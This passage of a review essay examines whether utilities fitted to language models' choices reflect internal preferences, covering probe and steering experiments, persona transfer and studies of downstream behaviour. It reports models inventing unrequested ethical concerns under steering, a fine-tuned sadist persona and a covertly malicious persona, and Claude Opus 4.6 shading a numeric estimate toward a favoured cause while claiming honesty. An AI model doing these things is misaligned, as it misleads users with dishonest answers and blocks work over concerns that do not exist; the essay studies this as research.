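This is the most serious problem with equating the fitted utility and the probe's score. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the network may spread the information over many directions, or that removing one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a change. A value stored redundantly would still satisfy the causal view, but to show that the network stores one, researchers would have to remove more directions and find that choices deteriorate in the expected way.

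Training can also give a model preferences that the original probe doesn't capture. The researchers trained a version of Qwen on 1,485 examples to make it a sadist, and it then chose the harmful task 78% of the time when offered one. The probe trained on the original assistant predicted the sadist's utilities at a correlation of −0.10, and a probe trained on the sadist predicted the assistant's at 0.05. When tested on the version it was trained on, the assistant's probe reached a correlation of 0.94 and the sadist's reached 0.71.

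The results were better with Llama 3.1 8B, where the researchers tested eleven characters that another group had trained into the model. One of them hides malice in apparently helpful advice, and its utilities had a correlation of −0.14 with those of the ordinary assistant. The assistant's probe predicted the character's utilities with a correlation of 0.25. This correlation is weak, but a probe that tracked only the assistant's preferences wouldn't have produced it. The experiments used different models and different training, so it isn't clear why the probe failed on Qwen's sadist.

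### Goodness and truth

A direction that controls Gemma's choices might represent whether something is good in general, or even whether it is true, rather than how strongly Gemma prefers a task. The task probe scores true statements higher than false ones, by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen, though the researchers never trained it to distinguish them.

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, found a direction in model activations that combines approval and truth, which they call the valence–assent axis. They asked Qwen 2.5 14B to support or oppose 134 statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and took the direction in which its activations varied most. A statement's position along this direction correlated at 0.89 with the model's verdict. Steering along it also changed whether the model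 classified news headlines as positive or negative. When the model judged whether one letter comes before another in the alphabet, the same direction separated true from false statements almost exactly as well as a direction found from that task, and the statements' positions along the two directions correlated at 0.995. They found a similar axis in all eight models they tested.

Any two directions that cleanly separate true from false will correlate highly on such a task, so the correlation of 0.995 is less remarkable than it seems. The researchers also read the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. The axis might therefore represent a tendency to give an approving answer rather than the model's assessment of how good or true something is.

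Pushing along the axis made the model favour "correct" over "incorrect", but had no clear effect on its choice between "apple" and "banana". The axis may still be related to preferences, because Lu and colleagues applied the same push to the whole prompt, which should raise the value of both fruits equally. Gilg and colleagues pushed the two tasks in opposite directions, so their results could come from the same sort of axis.

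The persona experiments make it unlikely that the direction represents a fixed sense of goodness or truth. The evil persona reversed Gemma's scores for harmful and harmless tasks, and a compulsive liar persona reversed them for true and false statements, changing the gap from 1.9 standard deviations to −1.84. If the direction represents goodness, it must be goodness as the current character sees it, which is very close to an evaluative representation. A more direct test would find this direction and one for goodness or truth in the same network, remove what they share, and check whether the remainder of the first still predicts and steers choices between tasks.

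Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic also found directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by comparing the activations for stories the model wrote about each one. According to Gilg and colleagues, steering along these directions changed what the model wrote. A preference direction might overlap with several of them, for example by combining enthusiasm with an absence of disgust. But a model can represent that a character in a story is disgusted without being averse to anything itself. Finding a direction from the model's own choices avoids this ambiguity, but leaves it unclear what the direction means.

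### Harm, obedience and attention

Perhaps the probe mostly detects whether a request is harmful, since models are trained to refuse such requests. Steering Gemma by 5% in the favourable direction did raise its compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, and steering it in the opposite direction made it refuse some harmless ones. In long documents with no unethical content, steering part of the text in the unfavourable direction made Gemma raise invented ethical concerns in 49% of its responses, compared with 2% when the researchers steered an unrelated part.

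But harmfulness can't be the whole explanation. Refitting the utilities and the probe without the collection of harmful requests hardly changed the direction (its cosine with the original was 0.96), while leaving out a collection of ordinary instructions changed it more (0.71). Steering also controls choices between two harmless tasks, where there is nothing to refuse. Under strong favourable steering, Gemma sometimes turned down work as beneath it, so the steering didn't just make it agreeable.

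The direction might also represent obedience to the persona prompt. As Kross, Gemma would then score harmful tasks higher because choosing them follows the prompt, and a favourable push would make it choose the harmful task wherever the researchers applied the push. But when they applied a favourable push to the text of a harmless task, Gemma chose that task, against its instructions. The researchers had also trained the probe without a persona prompt.

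Their experiments with open-ended questions fit the obedience reading better. Gemma sometimes refused to play Kross, and a favourable push made it accept the role and give crueller answers. The same push didn't make the ordinary assistant cruel. So the direction may be related to willingness to play along, at least when the researchers steer the whole text instead of one option.

A third possible explanation is that steering only draws attention to a task, and a model is more likely to start on whichever task stands out. Gilg and colleagues say they can't exclude every explanation of this kind. Researchers could test this one by asking the model which of two tasks it would rather avoid. Steering in a task's favour should make the model name that task less often if the direction represents value, and more often if the direction only makes the task stand out.

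### Which option wins, or how often

If a fitted utility gap measures something in the network, the network should represent a value for each option, and the difference between the two values should predict how often the model picks one option over the other.

The correlations on new tasks are indirect evidence that a given difference in the probe's score goes with a given choice frequency. They imply that the scores account for about 75% of the variation in Gemma's utilities and 89% in Qwen's. But researchers derived those utilities from choice frequencies with the Thurstonian formula, so the correlations don't test the relationship between score and frequency directly. Counting how often the higher-scoring task wins wouldn't test it either. The experiments with cheese come closer, because they compare changes in score with changes in frequency. But "adore" strongly raises both and "hate"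 strongly lowers both, which alone could produce a high correlation.

Steering strength can be varied gradually, which seems to offer a better test. *Why Steering Works* (2026) reports that the log-odds of the steered preference rise roughly linearly with steering strength, until the steering is strong enough to disrupt the network. If Gemma's choices followed such a line exactly from 1% to 99%, steering at half the maximum strength would produce the favoured choice 91% of the time.

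However, Gemma's steering curve is an average over 150 pairs, so it could be smooth even if Gemma switches its choice abruptly on every pair, at a different steering strength for each. Plotting a separate curve for each pair would show whether this happens.

The following test would bear on the question more directly:

1. Read the probe's score for each task on its own.
2. For pairs left out of the training, compare the difference between the two scores with the logit difference when the model chooses, averaged over both orders. Pairs with the same difference in score should have about the same logit difference, whatever the tasks are about.
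3. Raise one task's score by the amount that naturally separates it from a better-liked task. Its logit differences against all other tasks should then come close to those of the better-liked one.

Gilg and colleagues did not make this comparison. A good result would support the causal view of the gaps as well as the ranking. A bad result on the second step wouldn't fully refute the causal view, because the value machine also fails that step, since it picks the higher value however small the difference. Failure on the third step would be stronger evidence against it, because changing a value that the network uses in every comparison should affect all of those comparisons.

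### Whose preferences they are

The evil persona's utilities correlated at −0.146 with the assistant's. If the assistant's probe tracked only the assistant's preferences, its scores for tasks presented to the evil persona should have had a similar correlation with that persona's utilities. Instead, the correlation was +0.243. Seven personas, including a mathematician and a slacker, were tested, and in all 42 pairings of one persona's probe with another persona, the probe's scores correlated better with the second persona's utilities than the first persona's utilities did. Steering along the assistant's direction also moved the choices of the other six personas from about 5% to 95% on average.

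But the personas share this direction only partly. A correlation of 0.243 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities. When the researchers applied probes from one persona to another, among the six personas other than the assistant, the predictions correlated at 0.43 on average with the utilities of the persona making the choices, and at 0.67 with those of the persona the probe came from. So a probe's predictions still strongly reflect its original persona. Gilg and colleagues call the representation "largely shared across personas" in their abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference. In their full paper, they make the more cautious claim that some preference information transfers, which fits these numbers better.

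Some writers imagine that a single hidden agent plays all the personas. If that agent resembled the assistant, probes trained on other personas should be skewed towards the assistant's preferences. They were skewed no more towards the assistant's preferences than towards those of several other personas. This is evidence against a hidden agent that resembles the assistant, but not against one whose preferences are unlike those of any of the seven personas.

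Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, ask which entity any mental states of a language model would belong to. Both also worked on the preference experiments, and they cite the evil persona result as evidence that the network represents what the current persona prefers. They understand a persona as a stable, recognisable profile of behaviour that can be described as a character with beliefs and values. The helpful assistant is the clearest example.

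The philosopher David Chalmers considers several candidates and prefers the thread, the series of processes that carry a conversation forward, even if a company switches to a different model partway through. As Beckmann and Butlin describe his argument, he rejects the model because it is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation, and its behaviour varies too much between contexts to fit one set of beliefs and desires. Hardware is a poor candidate too, because one conversation can move between servers and one chip can handle many conversations.

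Beckmann and Butlin think switching models creates a new subject. While a model writes, it stores intermediate results for each token and uses them later. In one example, Claude had to rhyme with "grab it" and activated a feature for "rabbit" before it began the next line. A different model can't use these stored results, so it has to process the transcript again and may plan another ending. Beckmann and Butlin therefore prefer the virtual instance, which is one model running in one conversation, to the thread. But a user can sometimes make a model change character within a conversation, so they also defend two views that identify the subject partly by its persona.

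These views have an odd consequence for fitted utilities, because researchers normally ask each forced-choice question in a new conversation:

| View | The subject | Do all the assistant's choices have the same subject? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | The network, whatever character it plays | Yes, and it also makes the evil persona's choices |
| Thread | One conversation, even if the model changes | No |
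| Virtual instance | One model in one conversation | No |
| Instance-persona | One persona in one conversation | No |
| Model-persona | One persona of one model, in all its conversations | Yes |

On three of the five views, a utility function describes thousands of brief subjects that each made a single choice. These subjects would be unusually alike, since they all run on the same weights, and each could have an internal value that caused its choice. But none would have ranked 6,000 tasks. If the fitted utilities belong to a single subject with one consistent set of preferences, the best candidate is the assistant as played by a particular model. A probe that detects the assistant's preferences might not detect those of other characters the same network can play.

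## Whether the numbers predict behaviour outside the choice test

A model that picks between pairs of outcomes also writes essays, gives advice and operates software. If its fitted utilities measure something that drives its actions, they should help predict what it does elsewhere. Suppose a model ranks a cure for cancer far above a kayak. If that ranking reflects something that drives its actions, the model should work harder on an essay that could pay for cancer research than on one that could pay for a kayak. We have no reason to expect this difference if the ranking only summarises its answers in the choice test.

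In the first online debate about the findings of Mazeika and colleagues, one critic argued that multiple-choice answers can't support claims about utility maximisation. The critic wrote that most people take the term to mean that an AI acts consistently with some utility function in very different settings, where its actions have at least slightly real consequences. Another participant replied that the only way to make a language model act is to ask it which action to take, and that the researchers had done this. A model does act by writing text, as when it sends an email by writing a command that software carries out, but that command has effects the model can anticipate, while picking "A" has none. Naming a painting to save from a fire has no such effects either, though the largest models' free-form answers to questions like this matched their utilities more than 60% of the time.

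### Preferred outcomes as a reward for good writing

Zhou and Ackerman offered the outcomes as prizes for writing. They tested seven models, whose fitted utilities had an average held-out accuracy of 94.4%. They told each model that it was competing against other writers and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its text won. The texts were essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on technical failures, and Chinese-to-English translations.

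For each comparison, a model wrote two texts for the same assignment. One prompt promised an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking, and the other an outcome from the bottom third. GPT-5.4 mini, for example, might write one essay to save 60 giant pandas and another to save one cockroach. Three other language models then judged which text was better, or declared a tie, without seeing the promised outcomes.

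The texts with the preferred reward won 51.2% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%). The preferred reward had no reliable advantage in any of the 28 combinations of model and task.

More than half of the 8,400 pairs were ties, so even the top of that interval would be a small effect. In 100 pairs, the preferred reward would produce the better text about 25 times and the worse text about 21 times, with 54 ties.

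The size of the utility gap didn't help predict the winner either. Each additional unit of utility multiplied the odds of winning by an estimated 1.03 (interval 0.93 to 1.14). This test is less precise. At the upper limit of the interval, a gap of four units would still raise the odds by about 70%.

### What the controls rule out

The rewards might have made no difference for reasons that have little to do with preferences, so Zhou and Ackerman ran further comparisons with the same kinds of text. The win rates below are for the first prompt in each row:

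| Prompts | Win rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred reward against less preferred reward | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Plea for maximum effort against no plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |
| Preferred reward against the ordinary prompt from the effort test | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |

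The models could write better than they did with the ordinary prompt, and the judges could detect the difference. The plea for effort easily beat that prompt, reliably improving the texts in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, but the preferred reward did not beat the ordinary prompt. The plea made essays about 17 words longer, while the preferred reward made them 0.3 words longer.

Rewards didn't reliably affect scores on programming and mathematics problems either. This is weak evidence, because a strong plea for effort didn't raise those scores, so the models were probably already performing as well as they could.

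A plea for effort is an instruction, though, and post-training teaches models to follow instructions. Its success shows that the quality of the writing can change, but we don't know whether any reward could change it. A promised benefit that does improve the texts would be a stronger control.

The models may also not have believed in the sponsor, which is harder to rule out. The best evidence on this point comes from the harmful causes, such as research on bioweapons that would target particular ethnic groups. The models sometimes refused to write anything for these causes. Even after the researchers removed the refusals, the texts were worse on average than those written when the prompt mentioned no cause, so the models didn't ignore the sentence about the sponsor.

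But a prompt that mentions bioweapons might make a model write worse even if the model doesn't believe the sponsor exists, because developers train models not to help with such things. Letting the models reason before they wrote essays didn't make the preferred rewards effective. One of the researchers has added that the models' reasoning rarely expressed suspicion about the scenario. This is weak evidence that they took the promised rewards seriously, since a model could discount the promise without its reasoning showing it.

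The choice of outcomes also limits what the null result covers. A low utility means only that an outcome ranks below the others, not that the model would prefer it not to happen. In three of the four domains, every outcome was a number of lives saved, so even the bottom third of those rankings contained hardly anything a model would try to prevent.

Political policies were the exception. Most models ranked a national ban on abortion near the bottom, for example. Among the tenth of pairs with the largest utility gaps, the preferred reward won 57.3% of the time. One of the researchers traced this to the policies and suggests that models wrote worse texts for those they ranked low. One group out of ten could stand out by chance, but together with the results for harmful causes, this suggests that disliking an outcome may lower the quality of a model's work even if liking one doesn't raise it.

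None of these controls tests whether preferences guide what a model selects without affecting how hard it works. A courier may prefer delivering flowers to gravel but drive equally carefully with either. Post-training could produce the same pattern in models, since it rewards good answers regardless of who benefits from them. An experiment could test this by having the model allocate its effort, for example by dividing ten drafts between two competitions with different rewards.

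### Advice, refusals and accuracy

A study from the UK AI Security Institute covers a wider range of behaviour. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested five leading models, which they don't name, on 72 entities that could receive a donation. They ranked the entities from each model's choices between all 2,556 pairs, then compared this ranking with the model's behaviour in separate conversations:

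| Behaviour | Correlation with the ranking |
| --- | --- |
| Advising a user which of two entities should get $1,000 | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing $100,000 among 36 entities | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing less often to advise on higher-ranked entities | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Answering more questions correctly when the prize would go to higher-ranked entities | 0.64 and 0.55 in two models, −0.24 in a third, no clear correlation in the others |

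The rankings and the advice could correlate highly even if the model didn't want any of the entities to receive the money. The researchers obtained the rankings by asking which entity "has the most positive impact on the world". A model with a consistent opinion about this will give similar answers when a user asks where to donate.

Refusals are better evidence of a preference, because nobody asked the models to withhold advice. But low-ranked entities may also be more controversial. Three models cited neutrality in 27–30% of their refusals involving the least preferred quarter of entities, but in only 1–2% of those involving the most preferred quarter. A model that avoids controversy would show the same pattern even if it had no preference about who got the money.

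The test of accuracy resembles Zhou and Ackerman's experiment more closely. A user asks for help with the last question in a competition and promises to donate the $1,000 prize to one of the entities. Each question is about a short passage and has a yes-or-no answer, which a grader can check objectively.

In the model with the strongest positive correlation, accuracy rose only from 88.9% when the least preferred entities would benefit to 89.5% when the most preferred would, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. Another model tended to do worse when a preferred entity would benefit.

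Slama and colleagues also set harder tasks that required web searches or hacking. They compared each model's five favourite entities with its five least favourite and found no significant differences. But they had only 53 tasks of one kind and 16 of the other, too few to detect an effect as small as the one on the reading questions.

They suggest two explanations for the weak effects on performance. Training to be helpful may suppress preferences that would otherwise affect a model's work, or the rankings may reflect associations from the training text that never had much influence on behaviour. If the first explanation is right, preferences should matter more in models with less of this training. Researchers could test this by comparing versions of one model from different stages of post-training.

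### Persistence, estimates and random picks

There is some evidence that models persist longer when they like the result. In an exploratory experiment in *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) told three models to send 0.01 bitcoin to a recipient using a tool that always returned an error. They counted each model's attempts before it gave up, and separately asked it to rate how much it would like a $10 donation to that recipient.

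The correlation between the ratings and the average number of attempts was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With only about 15 recipients, the two lower correlations could have arisen by chance. Opus and Gemini were most persistent when they could choose the recipient themselves, more so than when the researchers assigned them the same recipients.

This result can be reconciled with the results for writing if preferences affect what models choose but have little influence on the quality of their work. Persistence is a series of choices, because a model has to decide after every failed payment whether to try again, whereas it makes no such decision when it writes an essay in one go. Alternatively, models might give up sooner when they have misgivings about a recipient. All three refused outright to send money to a "Hamas-linked Charity", and milder misgivings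 might reduce persistence in a way that looks the same as a weak preference.

Another experiment in the same paper is relevant to whether models take promised donations seriously. A user asks for an accurate estimate, such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentions a bet that will send a donation to a good cause if the estimate falls on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it falls on the other. Most of the models gave different estimates depending on which side favoured the good cause. In one example, an estimate below 40 million would benefit the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 began with 54 million and kept revising its estimate until it reached 36 million, claiming throughout that it was being honest.

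So a promised donation can change a model's answer. But Betley and colleagues inferred the preference for good causes from the estimates themselves, so the experiment doesn't test whether a ranking from forced choices predicts anything. A model can also get under 40 million just by selecting an answer, without doing better work.

A third experiment did measure preferences separately. In it, a group of friends in Los Angeles asked the model to pick one of two activities completely at random. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often picked the activity they had rated higher in another conversation, even when they had a clock they could have used to randomise. The ratings therefore predicted choices in which the models were supposed to ignore their preferences. However, an activity might do well in both tests only because it appears often in training text.

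### Utilities inferred from medical decisions

Most of these studies start with stated preferences and look for their effects. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research instead started with practical decisions and inferred the utilities from them. The decisions were simplified medical diagnoses in cases of heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants.

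For each case, a model estimated the probability p that the patient had the illness. In a separate conversation, it diagnosed the patient as ill or healthy, or deferred the decision. The researchers then estimated how costly the model's decisions implied that each kind of mistake was. If a false alarm costs F, a missed illness M and a deferral D, the expected costs are:

- (1 − p)F for a diagnosis of "ill"
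- pM for a diagnosis of "healthy"
- D for deferring

Suppose the losses are 1 for a false alarm (F), 4 for a missed illness (M) and 0.5 for deferring (D). The option with the lowest expected loss is "healthy" when the probability of illness, p, is below 12.5%, "ill" when it is above 50%, and deferral in between. A patient with a 10% chance of illness should therefore get a diagnosis of "healthy". But if the model's stated objective treats a missed illness as ten times as bad as a false alarm, that diagnosis has an expected loss of 1, so the model should defer. Diagnosing the patient as healthy would then be inconsistent with its stated objective.

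The researchers fitted the costs with the same kind of random utility model that others use for forced choices. They also asked the models what costs they would use, then calculated how often each set of costs led to the decision that the model had actually made:

| Model | Costs the model stated | Costs fitted to its decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% |
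| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% |

The comparison favours the fitted costs, because the researchers chose them to match these same decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time in some of the settings, and any set of costs that makes the cost of deferral low enough will reproduce that. But the stated costs also predict poorly on their own. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's stated costs matched fewer than a third of its decisions, the share that picking one of the three options at random would match. All the models tended to overstate how much more weight their decisions gave to a missed illness than to a false alarm.

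A fairer test of the fitted costs is whether they predict the effect of changing the prompt. Yamin and colleagues instructed the models to use particular costs and predicted how much this would improve each model's decisions, as measured by those costs. They assumed that the model would adopt the new costs and keep the same beliefs. The predicted and actual improvements had a correlation of 0.56, so the fitted costs were of some use in predicting behaviour under a new prompt.

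The fitted costs predicted behaviour less well when the prompt gave the models accurate probabilities of illness instead. If the costs were a stable feature of a model, it should have combined them with the better probabilities, but the correlation between predicted and actual improvements was −0.26. The models became more willing to make a diagnosis once the prompt contained an explicit probability, as if deferring had become more costly. Utilities that describe a model's decisions fairly well can therefore predict them poorly after a single number is added to the prompt.

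### From one game to another

In games with other players, a choice also depends on what the chooser expects the others to do. A model may cooperate because it cares about the other player, or because it expects cooperation in return. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) studied three games in which a player's own interest conflicts with the group's. In one, the players draw on a shared resource that they can exhaust.

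They measured how much weight each model gave to its own payoff, the payoffs of others, equality and the environment. They estimated these weights separately from 15 standard behavioural economics tests and from the model's play in the games. To vary the weights, they had the models role-play characters with 24 different profiles.

The preferences from the standard tests did not consistently predict how the models played. But when the researchers fitted a formula to a model's play in one game, it still had some predictive value in the others. The formula combines a utility function with several ways of falling short of the best decision, such as planning only one round ahead, repeating the last move or choosing at random. Without these additions, a player that uses up the shared resource because it doesn't plan ahead would look selfish.

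This is the clearest sign in these studies that utilities can carry over from one setting to another. But some of the success may come from habits, such as repeating the last move, which could carry over without any shared values.

### A ranking that predicts choices but not effort

An economist who treats utility as a summary of choices would not be surprised that GPT-5.4 mini writes equally well for pandas and a cockroach, because essay quality isn't one of the choices that its utilities summarise. She could also treat effort as a kind of choice. The model would then be indifferent between the two rewards when it writes essays, so it would need one utility function for answering questions and another for writing essays. This is consistent with her view, but it makes each function less useful.

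Someone with the dispositional view has to say what the model is disposed to do. Salt dissolves in water but not in cooking oil, and we still call it soluble. Similarly, a model could have a stable tendency to pick the pandas but no tendency to work harder for them. Guala's account also requires the agent to believe that its options are available, so if the models didn't believe the sponsor was real, the experiment never created the conditions in which their preferences would show. If they did believe it, we can still say they prefer saving the pandas, but "prefer" then implies less than it would about a person.

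The result is compatible with the causal view if the internal value affects only the comparison between options. Steering can control which of two tasks Gemma picks, and the value might affect that choice without affecting how carefully Gemma writes. The result does count against a stronger version of the view, in which the value is a general motive for action.

Researchers could test this by applying a preference probe to the sentence about the reward while a model writes. If the pandas score higher than the cockroach and the essays are equally good, the model represents the value but doesn't use it to improve its writing. If the scores are the same, the model may evaluate the outcomes only when it is asked to choose between them.
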